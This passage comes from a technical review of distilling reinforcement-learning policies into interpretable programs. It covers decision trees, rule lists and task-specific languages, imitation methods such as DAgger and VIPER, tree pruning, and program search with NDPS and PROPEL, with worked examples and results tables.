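One such test exactly reproduces the MountainCar policy's choice between left and right. In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) also put a linear formula in each leaf, so the tree can output a continuous action such as a force. They point out that an oblique tree can follow a curved boundary with far fewer tests than an ordinary tree.

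Each test is harder to read, however, since it can involve every feature. Developers can make the tests simpler by forcing most of the weights to zero. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) went further and limited each test to a single feature or the difference between two features. In an Atari game, the difference between a player's current and previous positions is its speed, and the difference between the positions of two objects is a distance. Trees of 64 nodes with these tests matched or beat the neural expert on six of eight Atari games, while ordinary trees scored far lower even when they were large.

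On a crop simulator, the same restriction produced a program that was harder to read than the policy it copied. That policy was a human rule that applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The distilled program matched its actions perfectly, and an agricultural expert agreed that it used sensible features. But the program has five tests, and the first checks whether "nitrogen - days_planting" is below −17.5. Subtracting a number of days from an amount of nitrogen has no agricultural meaning.

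### Rule lists

A rule list consists of if-then rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that applies gives the action. It can express the same boundaries as a decision tree, because every path through a tree can become a rule. It can also be shorter, because a general rule at the end can cover every case the specific rules before it miss.

Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, distilled a policy for a 20-by-20 grid in which an agent walks to the top right corner. In most cells, going up and going right are equally good, so two rules were enough:

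```
1. if X ≤ 18: go right
2. if X = 19: go up
```

These rules don't account for a muddy area near the centre of the grid, where the agent loses extra reward. Coppens and colleagues then refined the list so that the agent avoids the mud, which increased it to seven rules. One of the new rules is to go up whenever X is at most 18 and Y is 11. Of the 19 cells that meet this condition, the rule applies only to the one at X = 9, because earlier rules already handle every other cell in that row.

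Before applying a rule in a rule list, a reader therefore has to check that every earlier rule fails. The same paper gives ten rules for the video game Super Mario, the last of which makes Mario jump if nothing else applies, so a reader has to reject the other nine before using it. The ten rules summarised the network's behaviour but earned low returns because they made Mario jump too often and move right too rarely. Refinement brought the return close to the network's but made the rules longer, including one with seven conditions.

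### Task-specific programs and logic rules

A domain-specific language is a small programming language for one task. A grammar defines which programs are allowed. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, in *Revisiting the Assessment of Programmatic Policy Interpretability*, give a toy grammar in which every program has the form "if B then C", where B is one of two conditions and C is one of two commands. It allows exactly four programs. Practical languages add more commands, and sometimes loops. In MicroRTS, a strategy game in which each player controls many units, part of a policy can look like this:

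```
for each unit u:
    if u can harvest: send u to harvest
```

These two lines work for three units or thirty, whereas a tree would need separate tests for each unit. They are short partly because "harvest" stands for a series of movements that someone else programmed. A reader who doesn't know what that command does can't work out the next move.

If a program has loops, a reader may also be unable to predict its next action from the current state alone. Bashir and colleagues describe programs for Karel, a simulated robot for teaching programming, that start once and run for the whole episode. If a program tells Karel to move twice and then turn, a reader needs to know which step the robot has reached. The MicroRTS programs start again at every time step, so they don't have this problem.

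*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) found that programs' reported advantage over networks in situations outside their training came partly from factors that earlier experiments hadn't controlled. It recommends testing programs on tasks that need structures such as stacks (lists in which the last item added is the first removed), which are hard for networks to learn. The ability to express such structures is useful only if a task needs them, and programs can still be long. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) limits its scheduling programs to a depth of four because large programs are hard to understand.

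First-order logic rules handle varying numbers of objects without a loop. A rule names an action and the conditions for taking it:

jump ← enemy(E), ahead(E), close(E)

This means "jump if some object E is an enemy, is ahead and is close". To apply the rule, a reader looks for any object that meets all three conditions. Adding enemies to the game makes the search longer but doesn't change the rule. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) uses Prolog, a programming language based on such rules, to turn a trained policy into a runnable program.

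Someone has to decide what counts as "close", and usually has to supply the conditions before learning begins. Coppens and colleagues warn that a poor choice of concepts can prevent the agent from learning any good policy. Some researchers instead use fuzzy rules, in which a condition such as "close" can be partly true. Saulières describes four works that use fuzzy rules and eight that use first-order logic.

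### Very small neural networks

Kohler and colleagues' 2025 evaluation also includes neural networks small enough to write out. A common type of hidden unit, called a ReLU, replaces a negative sum with zero:

hⱼ = max(0, wⱼ₁s₁ + … + wⱼₚsₚ + bⱼ)

The network then computes the action scores from the hidden values, just as a linear policy computes them from the features. Hidden units let the boundary between actions bend, unlike in a linear policy, but the reader has to do two rounds of arithmetic.

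This table compares the classes for a task with p features and k actions.

| Class | How to find one action | How length grows |
|---|---|---|
| Linear policy | Compute k sums and take the largest | k(p + 1) numbers |
| Decision tree | Follow one path of simple tests | With the number of tests; each test stays the same length |
| Oblique tree | Follow one path, computing a sum at each test | Up to p + 1 numbers per test |
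| Rule list | Check rules in order until one applies | With the number of rules and their conditions |
| Task-specific program | Trace the code, including any loops | With the number of commands |
| First-order logic rules | Look for objects that meet a rule's conditions | With the number of relations, not objects |
| Network with one layer of h hidden units | Compute h sums, then k more | h(p + 1) + k(h + 1) numbers |

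The order of the classes from shortest to longest depends on the number of features and actions. The linear policy for MountainCar has 9 numbers, while a network with two hidden units for the same task would have 15. With 54 features and 18 actions, a linear policy has 990 numbers and a network with two hidden units has only 164, though such a network might be too simple to perform well.

### Why the label "program" guarantees nothing

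Saulières defines a program as a "symbolic, executable, and understandable" representation of a policy. This definition assumes that the program is understandable, which a developer would need to demonstrate. Bashir and colleagues note that a neural network is also a program, written in a language whose grammar allows the programmer to add layers and units. Unfolding shows this, because it turns both trees and networks into ordinary code.

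Trees and networks are also more similar than they look. Orfanos and Lelis proved that every fully connected ReLU network with a single output has an equivalent oblique tree. For a given state, each hidden unit is either on, passing its sum forward, or off, giving zero. Once it is known which units are on, the network reduces to a weighted sum of the features. A tree can therefore test the units one by one and put the resulting sum in the leaf.

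Their example is a network with two inputs and three hidden units:

```
z1 = −2.7x1 − 0.8x2 − 0.4
z2 = 0.2x1 + 2.0x2 + 0.6
z3 = 1.0x1 − 0.1x2 + 1.2
output = −2.0·max(0, z1) − 2.4·max(0, z2) + 1.2·max(0, z3) + 1.4
```

At x1 = 0.5 and x2 = −0.5, the three sums z1, z2 and z3 are −1.35, −0.30 and 1.75, so only the third unit is on. The output is 1.2 × 1.75 + 1.4 = 3.5. The equivalent tree tests whether z1, z2 and z3 are positive, in that order, and follows the no, no and yes branches to a leaf with the formula 1.2x1 − 0.12x2 + 2.84, which also gives 3.5. When there are several actions, the tree adds tests that compare their scores.

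*Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) studies a related type of network, whose output depends only on which ReLU units are on. It proves that every such network has an equivalent oblique tree, and vice versa. Because the tests share weights, a network with only M units can represent a tree with 2ᴹ − 1 tests, but networks of that size can't represent every tree of depth M.

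A network with 128 ReLU units could thus become a tree with more than 10³⁸ tests. In practice, agents use only a tiny fraction of the possible paths. Orfanos and Lelis converted networks with 32 hidden units, which together allow over four billion on-off patterns. Over 100 episodes, the agents encountered between about 190 and 5,000 of them, depending on the task. Removing the unused paths makes a tree manageable for a computer, but thousands of leaves, each with its own formula, are still too many for a person. Orfanos and Lelis acknowledge that they assumed their trees were interpretable without testing this.

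### Choosing the features

Lipton's requirement that inputs have an intuitive meaning applies to all of these classes. An Atari screen has 210 × 160 pixels with three colour values each, so a linear policy on the raw pixels would need 100,800 weights for each action. In their 2024 work on Atari, Kohler and colleagues instead used OCAtari, which reads the coordinates of the objects on the screen from the game's memory. A program can then test how far the player is from the ball.

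Even object coordinates can be too numerous for oblique tests, which can subtract one coordinate from another. The submarine game Seaquest has 172 coordinates, which form 14,706 pairs. Kohler and colleagues removed features that never change, such as the horizontal position of a paddle that moves only up and down. In Seaquest, this left 54 features and 1,431 pairs. Without this step, the computer ran out of memory while fitting oblique trees to the games with the most features.

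If the input lacks an important feature, no policy class can make up for it. An agent in Seaquest has to surface before its oxygen runs out, but it can't learn when to do so if the list of objects leaves out the oxygen bar. In Ms. Pac-Man, some object detectors treat the walls of the maze as background, so a policy based on their output gets no information about where it can move.

The right features also depend on who will read the policy. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) distills a power grid policy into a tree with 100 leaves. The tree first tests which busbar (a shared conductor in a substation) element 8 is connected to. An engineer who knows that grid may understand this test at once, but most other people won't. The Mario rules include a similarly obscure condition on the square at (0, 4), and Coppens and colleagues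 suggest replacing those coordinates with "right of Mario".

Better features can also make a simpler class of program enough. The Pong tree from Bastani and colleagues uses only ordinary tests, but its inputs already include speeds. The Atari trees from Kohler and colleagues had to compute speeds by subtracting positions, which may be one reason they needed oblique tests. If a developer supplies speeds and distances as features, the policy doesn't have to compute them, and readers see them under familiar names.

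Outside a simulator, a robot with a camera usually needs a neural network to extract those features, such as the positions of objects, before a readable policy can use them. The policy then shows that the robot turned left because the network detected an obstacle on the right, but not why the network detected one there.

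## Fitting a program to the network by imitation

Once a developer has a trained expert and has chosen a policy class, they fit the student to the expert's actions. The hard part is choosing which states to train on, because the student's actions affect which states it reaches later.

### Behaviour cloning

The simplest method, behaviour cloning, runs the expert for a number of episodes and fits the student to the recorded pairs of states and actions.

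For a decision tree, the usual fitting algorithm is CART, which dates from 1984. It starts with all the pairs in one group, tries many features and thresholds, and keeps the test that splits the group into the two purest parts. One common measure of impurity is:

impurity = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Here p₁ is the share of pairs in the group with the first action, p₂ the share with the second, and so on. The impurity is 0 if the expert always pushes left in a group of states, and 0.5 if it pushes left and right equally often. CART splits the resulting groups in the same way until it reaches a limit on the tree's size, then gives each leaf its most common action. It never revises an earlier test, so it can miss the best tree of a given size.

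A cloned policy's mistakes can compound. If a cart-pole student pushes the wrong way, the pole may reach a steep lean that is rare in the expert's episodes, so the next push is more likely to be wrong too. An image classifier doesn't have this problem, because mislabeling one photo doesn't make the next one harder.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, saw this happen in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a person drove laps of a track floating in space, and the researchers fitted a linear policy that steered according to the colours on the screen. Recording more laps didn't reduce the policy's falls, because the laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The cloned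 policy often got stuck against obstacles because its data contained no examples of getting free.

The same paper gives a bound on how bad this can get. Suppose that an episode lasts T steps, that no step can cost more than 1, and that the student disagrees with the expert in a share ε of the states the expert visits. Then:

return(student) ≥ return(expert) − T²ε

The bound grows with T² because the student has T chances to make its first mistake, and one mistake can spoil all the remaining steps, of which there may be nearly T. In cart-pole with 500 steps, a student with 99 percent fidelity has ε = 0.01, so the bound allows a loss of 2,500 steps, five times the length of the episode. To guarantee a loss of at most 5 steps, the student could disagree with the expert in only one state out of 50,000. Many cloned policies do much better than this, but on some tasks the loss does grow with T².

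### DAgger

DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross and colleagues introduced in that paper, collects data in the states that the student reaches:

1. Fit a first student by behaviour cloning.
2. Run the current student. In every state it reaches, record the action the expert would have taken there.
3. Add these pairs to all the earlier ones and fit a new student.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, then keep the student that performs best in a separate test.

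If the student lets the pole lean ten degrees in the cart-pole task, the next round's data will include the expert's action at that angle. A human expert would find it tedious to label thousands of states without controlling the cart. A neural expert can label them with very little computation, so DAgger is a natural choice for distillation.

In Super Tux Kart, after 15 training rounds of one lap each, the policy never fell off the track. In Mario, the early students got stuck at obstacles and the expert labelled those positions, so DAgger eventually produced policies that could get past the obstacles.

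The bound for DAgger replaces one factor of T with a number u, the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards:

return(student) ≥ return(expert) − uTε − a constant

Now ε measures disagreement in states that the students reached during training. The bound follows from an exact formula for the gap between the two returns:

return(expert) − return(student) = sum over all steps of the average of V(s) − Q(s,a)

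V and Q are the expert's value functions, and s and a are the student's states and actions. A step adds nothing to the sum if the two policies agree and at most u if they disagree, so the total over T steps is at most uTε.

Suppose the expert can recover from any wrong push with a loss of 5 steps, so u = 5. Under DAgger's bound, a student that disagrees with the expert in one state out of 500 then loses at most 5 steps in a 500-step episode, leaving aside the constant. Cloning needs a student 100 times more accurate for the same guarantee. But u can be as large as T. As Bastani and colleagues point out, all future reward is lost once the pole hits the ground, so in cart-pole the bound for DAgger may be no better than the one for cloning.

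DAgger's guarantee also requires a fitting method that does nearly as well, over all the rounds, as the best single policy in the class. Such methods exist for some kinds of student but not for decision trees, so Bastani and colleagues describe their use of CART as a heuristic. The bounds help explain why DAgger tends to work with trees, but they don't guarantee anything about a particular tree.

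### Students too simple to copy the expert

Later theory has made cloning look better than the T² bound suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that the cloned policy's shortfall from the expert need only grow in proportion to T if the expert is deterministic, the same policy applies at every step, and the fitting uses the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises confident errors. Without further assumptions, methods like DAgger can't improve on this result.

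This result assumes that the policy class contains the expert. Distillation into a readable program usually breaks that assumption by design, since a tree with 16 leaves can't choose the same action in every state as a network with thousands of weights. According to *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025), a learner that can't avoid some mistakes has to interact with the environment to find out which ones seriously hurt its performance.

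Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens as the student shrinks in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*. Their experts for four Gymnasium tasks were networks with two layers of 64 units, and their students also had two layers, with between 2 and 64 units in each. Cloning and DAgger both performed well with 64-unit layers, but both methods did worse as the students got smaller, so collecting data in the right states doesn't make up for a student that is too simple.

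Viano and colleagues' method, OVI, did well even when the student network had two units per layer. It also queries the expert in states the student reaches, but it fits a value function and derives the policy from that, so the student doesn't have to match the expert's choice between two equally good actions. All the students in these experiments were networks, so it isn't clear how much OVI would help with trees.

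### Weighting states by what is at stake

Like fidelity, DAgger counts every disagreement equally, however much it costs. Q-DAgger, which Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2018, gives each state a weight:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s,a)

The minimum is over all actions, so the weight is the value the agent would lose by taking the worst action once and then following the expert. In a state with two actions, Q values of 90 and 10 give a weight of 80, while Q values of 95 and 94 give a weight of 1.

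The weights matter most when the student can't get every state right. Suppose the data contain 31 records with a single feature x, and the student is a tree with one test:

| x | Records | Q for left | Q for right | Expert's action | Weight per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90 | 10 | left | 80 |
| 2 | 20 | 94 | 95 | right | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 95 | 94 | left | 1 |

The expert's action changes twice as x increases, so one test can't reproduce it. Without weights, CART goes right if x is below 2.5 and left otherwise. This tree matches 30 of the 31 records but is wrong at x = 1, where the mistake loses 80 in value. With weights, CART goes left if x is below 1.5 and right otherwise. This tree is wrong on all ten records at x = 3, where each mistake loses only 1. Weighting therefore lowers fidelity on these records from 97 to 68 percent but reduces the total value lost from 80 to 10.

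VIPER is the version of Q-DAgger that Bastani and colleagues designed for decision trees. In each round, it draws a new dataset, choosing records with probability proportional to their weights, and fits a tree to it with unmodified CART. In the example, the record at x = 1 would make up about 73 percent of the draws.

The bound for Q-DAgger does not contain u, but the weights now count towards ε, and a weight can be as large as T. The bound is therefore an improvement only if the student is accurate in the critical states. With more than two actions, the weight can also overstate the harm of a mistake, because the action the student chooses may be much less harmful than the worst one.

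### VIPER's results and later tests

Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with DAgger on Atari Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. They fitted trees with depth limits from 4 to 16 and looked for the smallest tree that reached each score, counting both tests and leaves as nodes.

| Score in Pong | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

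Raising the score from 20 to a perfect 21 made VIPER's tree six times larger, so someone who wanted to read the tree might prefer the version that occasionally loses a point.

On a simplified Pong with one paddle, a tree with 31 nodes played perfectly. On half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that has to run, a tree earned a reward of 4,014 compared with the network's 4,189, but it needed 9,757 nodes. These 2018 results showed that a tree could perform about as well as a deep network on such tasks.

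In their 2024 work on Atari, Kohler and colleagues did not find this size advantage on the original Pong, where DAgger and Q-DAgger trees of the same size performed about equally well. They suggested that the reason may have been less accurate Q values from their experts, their use of oblique tests, or their limit on the number of leaves rather than the depth. They also used the average Q value over actions instead of V(s) in their weights.

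*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) agrees that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's, but finds that they don't offer the best trade-off between size and performance. Some of this shortfall comes from imitation, because the best small policy may behave differently from the expert. *SPOT* (2025) calls this problem an "imitation gap".

### Experts without usable Q values

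Q-DAgger needs the expert's Q value for every action, and many popular algorithms don't provide it.

| Expert's algorithm | What it learns | Can Q-DAgger use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network | Q(s,a) for each of a few actions | Yes |
| Proximal policy optimization (PPO) | Action probabilities and V(s) | Only with a substitute for Q |
| Soft actor-critic (SAC) | Q(s,a) for continuous actions | No |

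SAC does learn a Q function, but its actions are continuous numbers, such as the forces on a robot's joints, so there is no short list of actions to take the minimum over. Counting agreements also makes little sense, because a force of 0.51 instead of 0.50 counts as a disagreement but is hardly a mistake.

For PPO with discrete actions, Bastani and colleagues used the logarithm of each action's probability in place of its Q value. If an expert pushes left with probability 0.99 and right with probability 0.01, the two logarithms differ by about 4.6. With probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, they differ by about 0.2. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* uses a similar substitute, the difference between the network's two highest action scores before the network converts them to probabilities.

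Both substitutes measure how strongly the expert prefers an action, which may differ from how much the choice affects the outcome. For example, a network can strongly prefer one push when the pole is upright and either push would work. This may partly explain VIPER's mixed results with PPO experts in *DiPRL* (2026). The trees matched the expert on cart-pole but averaged 164 to the expert's 283 on LunarLander, where a spacecraft has to land gently. On DoorKey, where the agent has to find a key and unlock a door, they scored 0.55 to the expert's 0.97.

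### A comparison of 40,000 students

The largest comparison of these methods is the 2025 evaluation by Kohler and colleagues. They distilled about 40,000 students in 15 settings, each a policy class of a given size, such as trees with a certain limit on their leaves. About 35,000 of the students were for classic control tasks like cart-pole, 5,000 were for robots simulated in the physics engine MuJoCo, and 400 were for Atari games with object coordinates as features.

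DAgger produced better students than behavior cloning wherever Kohler and colleagues ran both. Their comparison doesn't show how useful Q-DAgger is in general, because they couldn't use it with their PPO and SAC experts.

The students nearly always matched their experts on classic control, but on average they fell short on MuJoCo and Atari. Nearly nine in ten of the 40,000 students were trained on classic control, so an average over all of them would mainly reflect the easiest tasks.

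*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* found a similar pattern for trees with up to 1,024 leaves:

| Task | Expert's return | Tree's return |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 488 |
| MountainCar | −101 | −102 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| Swimmer (MuJoCo) | 355 | 355 |
| HalfCheetah (MuJoCo) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d (MuJoCo) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

One likely reason for the losses on MuJoCo is that an ordinary tree gives one fixed action per leaf. A tree with 16 leaves can produce only 16 combinations of joint forces, while the expert can vary each force smoothly.

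Small errors may also build up faster. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the loss can grow exponentially with episode length, even in a stable physical system. It also reports early evidence that more complex policies may avoid this, but that doesn't help a developer who needs a simple policy.

### Choosing the rounds, samples and tree size

The number of rounds varies widely between published studies. Bastani and colleagues ran VIPER on Pong for 80 rounds of ten episodes, while Kohler and colleagues used 10 rounds of 10,000 steps in 2024. If the return is still rising in the last round, there were too few rounds. Ross and colleagues saw this in Mario when they let the expert keep control for much of the early training. If the return levelled off long before the end, the extra rounds only made the run longer.

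Returns go up and down between rounds, so all three groups kept the student with the highest return rather than the last one. The highest of 80 noisy scores is partly luck, so a developer should measure the chosen student's return again on new episodes before reporting it.

The number of samples matters less than their variety. In Mario, students that got stuck in early rounds filled the data with nearly identical records. Letting the expert act for a shrinking share of the steps raised the average distance slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030. If adding data in the same way no longer improves the return, the samples probably come from the wrong states, or the student is too simple to use them. If students from repeated runs perform very differently, there may be too little data, or the expert may be poorly trained. Kohler and colleagues saw such large differences with deep Q-networks that hadn't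 finished learning.

A developer can limit a tree's size by its depth or by its number of leaves. A leaf limit makes size easier to control, because a tree with K leaves always has K − 1 tests, while a tree of depth 15 can have from 15 to 32,767 tests. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* limited its trees by depth and fitted each one to 100,000 records. The leaves averaged about 56 records each at depth 15 and only 24 at depth 20. Leaves with so few records may reflect chance patterns in the sample.

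The leaf limit is too low if raising it clearly improves the return, and too high if a much smaller tree does just as well. You can't always tell from the size of the fitted tree that the limit is too high. On cart-pole, CART kept adding leaves well beyond what the task needed because the limit allowed it. On MountainCar, it stopped at 340 leaves even with a limit of 2,048.

### Pruning the finished tree

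A developer can also prune the tree after growing it. The safest way is to remove a test when both leaves under it choose the same action, since this never changes what the policy does. CART often produces such pairs because it chooses tests that make the groups purer, even if the action is the same on both sides. For example, a test might separate a group where the expert pushes left 95 percent of the time from one where it does so 60 percent of the time, and both leaves would push left.

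Other cuts do change it. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Mark Ringer and Michel Tokic compared three ways of making them. One lowers the maximum depth, and another replaces branches in which a single action already dominates. The third, Decision-tree Adaptive Constrained Pruning (DACP), uses the return to decide which cuts to keep:

1. Run the tree and count how often the agent visits each node.
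2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes.
3. Run the smaller tree and measure its return.
4. If the return is high enough, keep the cut. If not, split the batch in half and test each half separately.
5. Merge neighbouring leaves with the same action and start again, until no further cut passes.

Two settings define "high enough". One limits how much return a single cut can lose, and the other sets a floor for the whole process. With an original return of 500, a limit of 5 percent of that per cut and a floor of 80 percent, the first cut must leave at least 475. If it leaves 480, the next must leave at least 455, and no cut can take the return below 400.

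DACP gave the best results on most tasks. It reduced a cart-pole tree from eight leaves to six without loss, although with every method the return eventually dropped sharply. That drop is the clearest sign of too much pruning, but it may not be final, as these steps from a continuous version of LunarLander show:

| Leaves | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
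| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 |

The tree with 32 leaves did better than the one with 126. With a floor at 80 percent of the original return, DACP would have rejected the cuts that led through 116 leaves and might never have found the 32-leaf tree. At 116 leaves, the standard deviation across episodes was larger than the average, so some landings went very badly. With so much variation, a cut can pass or fail by chance unless the developer runs many episodes for each test.

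Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that counting visits also has the weakness that some rarely visited nodes are essential. For example, the branch that saves a falling pole may run once in a thousand episodes. Q-DAgger would give the states it handles a large weight, but DACP makes the branch one of the first candidates for removal. The check on the return protects the branch only if the pole starts to fall during the test. A developer can reduce this risk by starting some test episodes in difficult states.

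## Searching for a program in a task-specific language

CART can fit a decision tree because each test splits the records into two groups that it can handle separately. Neither CART nor gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, can fit a program with loops, memory or named commands. Developers have to search for such a program, often using a neural network to guide the search.

### Why gradient descent doesn't work

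Gradient descent changes a policy's numbers in tiny steps that improve its score. Like a decision tree, a program such as this one, for a strategy game, doesn't suit that method:

```
if distance to nearest enemy < 5: attack
else: harvest
```

Changing a 5 in the program to 5.001 will usually leave every action the same, so there is no gradient to follow. Replacing "attack" with "retreat", or adding a loop, can't be done in small steps.

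The number of possible programs also grows quickly as statements are nested. Suppose a language has 20 conditions and 10 commands. It allows 20 × 10 × 10 = 2,000 programs of the form "if B then C else D". If each branch can contain either a command or another statement of that form, it allows 20 × 2,010 × 2,010, or about 81 million programs. Most languages also let the programmer choose numbers, such as the 5 above.

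The developer can compare each candidate program's actions with the trained network's, state by state, so a driving program that handles straight roads correctly but crashes at the first bend counts as partly right. Searching directly for the program with the highest return gives less detailed feedback. It also requires running each candidate for a whole episode, and two similar programs can earn very different returns.

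### Neurally Directed Program Search

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, proposed writing policies in a high-level programming language instead of representing them as neural networks. They called this framework PIRL and their method of searching for programs Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS). Their main test was TORCS, a car-racing simulator in which the agent reads 29 sensors and sets the steering and acceleration.

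NDPS needs a sketch, a grammar that limits the form of the program. The TORCS sketch allows programs that switch between simple controllers depending on the sensor readings. People supply this general design, and the search finds the conditions and the numbers:

1. Train a network, drive one lap with it, and record the sensor readings and the network's actions.
2. Generate programs that fit the sketch and act much like the network. Run them and start from the one with the highest reward.
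3. Drive a lap with the current program. Record what the network would have done at each point, and add these records to the earlier ones.
4. List programs with a similar structure to the current one, giving priority to shorter ones, and tune their numbers to match the network's actions as closely as possible.
5. Measure the reward of the closest match. If it is higher than before, return to step 3. Otherwise, stop and keep the previous program.

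To find similar programs, NDPS deletes parts of the current one and regrows them using the rules of the sketch. It tunes the numbers with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to predict which values to try next. The quantity it minimises is:

distance = sum of |program's action − network's action| over all recorded inputs

Step 3 follows the same idea as DAgger.

### A driving program and its controllers

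The controllers in the sketch are PID controllers, which are standard in industry. A PID controller moves a sensor reading towards a target, and its output is the sum of three terms. The proportional term depends on the current error (the target minus the reading), the integral term on the sum of recent errors, and the derivative term on how fast the reading is changing.

NDPS found this acceleration program for a track called Aalborg, rewritten here with plainer names:

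```
if −0.001 < track_position < 0.001: target = 0.44
else: target = 0.40
error = target − engine_speed
acceleration = 3.97 × error
             + 0.01 × (sum of the last five errors)
             + 48.79 × (previous engine_speed − engine_speed)
```

Suppose the target is 0.40 and the engine speed has risen by 0.01 per step to 0.38. The three terms are about 0.08, 0.002 and −0.49, which add up to about −0.41. The program cuts the acceleration even though the engine speed is below its target, because the speed is rising quickly. If the engine speed had been steady at 0.38, the total would have been about 0.08.

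The condition raises the target when the car is in the centre of the track. If positions run from −1 at one edge to 1 at the other, the condition holds across only a thousandth of the track's width, so the car probably meets it only briefly each time. The steering program for Aalborg is a single PID controller, with no condition, that keeps the car near the centre.

An engineer who knows PID controllers could probably follow both programs. Verma and colleagues describe their programs as human-readable by construction and write that interpretability "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments". But they could have shown people the program and five recent readings and asked them whether the acceleration would rise or fall. Doshi-Velez and Kim had described this kind of test, called forward simulation, a year earlier.

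Reading a program can reveal mistakes that nobody could spot in a network's weights. One of the paper's shortest programs, for MountainCar, pushes left if the car is moving right faster than 0.0035 and is below position 0.25, and otherwise pushes right. Under Gymnasium's numbering of the actions, this works against the car's motion, so the car could never build up enough speed to climb the hill. But the paper reports an average return of −108, which counts as solving the task, so the printed program probably contains a mistake.

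### Lap times and unfamiliar tracks

The network drove faster than the program on both training tracks, by about 7 seconds on one and 49 on the other. Verma and colleagues also removed parts of NDPS to see which ones mattered:

| Policy | Lap time on CG-Speedway-1 | Lap time on Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| NDPS program | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| NDPS, no conditions allowed | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
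| Search without the network | 2:07.09 | No program in 12 hours |
| NDPS without new records (step 3) | No program in 12 hours | No program in 12 hours |
| NDPS without the sketch | No program in 12 hours | No program in 12 hours |

"No program" means the search found nothing that could complete the race. The search needed both the sketch and the new records, and without the network it succeeded only on the easier track. The conditions made almost no difference on CG-Speedway-1, where one controller each for steering and acceleration was enough.

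Verma and colleagues tested each policy on two tracks it hadn't trained on. The programs finished all four races, while the networks crashed in all four, after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres. The programs also steered more smoothly and coped better with faulty sensors. When the two sensors they relied on each had a 50% chance of failing, the CG-Speedway-1 program drove 1,976 metres before crashing and the network drove 21.

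The sketch may have helped by ruling out erratic steering. Slower driving may also explain part of the result, since it makes the car less likely to leave an unfamiliar road. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* found uncontrolled differences like this in earlier comparisons of programs and networks.

### PROPEL: improving the network and the program in turn

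NDPS copies a fixed network, which may behave in ways that no short program can match. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, introduced PROPEL, which alternates between two steps:

1. **Update.** Keep the current program π fixed and train a network f to correct it. The combined policy is h(s) = π(s) + λf(s), where λ is a small number that limits the correction.
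2. **Project.** Use h as the expert and search for a program that imitates it, collecting new records as DAgger does. This program becomes the new π.

If the program steers by 0.10 in some state and the correction adds 0.02, the next program should steer by about 0.12 there. Gradient descent on the network improves the policy, and the search then turns the improved policy back into a program. Because each correction is small, the search never has to imitate a policy very different from the last program.

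Verma and colleagues also proved a bound on how far the programs fall short of the best one in the language. Averaged over T rounds, the expected shortfall is at most a constant times:

σ√(1/T + ε) + β

σ measures the noise in the estimated direction of improvement, β is the systematic error in that estimate, and ε is the error from imperfect imitation. Imitation errors therefore don't accumulate from round to round. The proof assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy (bowl-shaped, so any local minimum is also the global minimum), which may not hold for a racing task.

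The experiments compared PROPEL with NDPS and VIPER over 25 runs. Each cell gives the median lap time in seconds and the share of runs that crashed:

| Policy | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten controller | 313 (0%) | 323 (0%) | 244 (0%) | 340 (0%) | 403 (0%) |
| Neural network | 79 (24%) | 90 (28%) | 101 (40%) | Crash (68%) | Crash (92%) |
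| NDPS program | 108 (24%) | 127 (28%) | 163 (40%) | Crash (68%) | Crash (92%) |
| VIPER tree | 84 (24%) | 88 (28%) | 111 (40%) | Crash (68%) | Crash (92%) |
| PROPEL program | 94 (4%) | 119 (4%) | 147 (12%) | 125 (16%) | 257 (16%) |
| PROPEL tree | 78 (4%) | 79 (4%) | 110 (16%) | 119 (24%) | 236 (36%) |

The NDPS programs and VIPER trees crashed exactly as often as the networks they imitated, presumably because they copied the networks' failures too. PROPEL crashed much less often, probably in part because it started from a slow handwritten controller that never crashed. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from trained networks instead, it failed on several tracks.

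PROPEL's controller programs, which use the task-specific language, were slower than its trees on all five tracks. But they crashed less often than the trees on the two hardest tracks and did better on unfamiliar ones.

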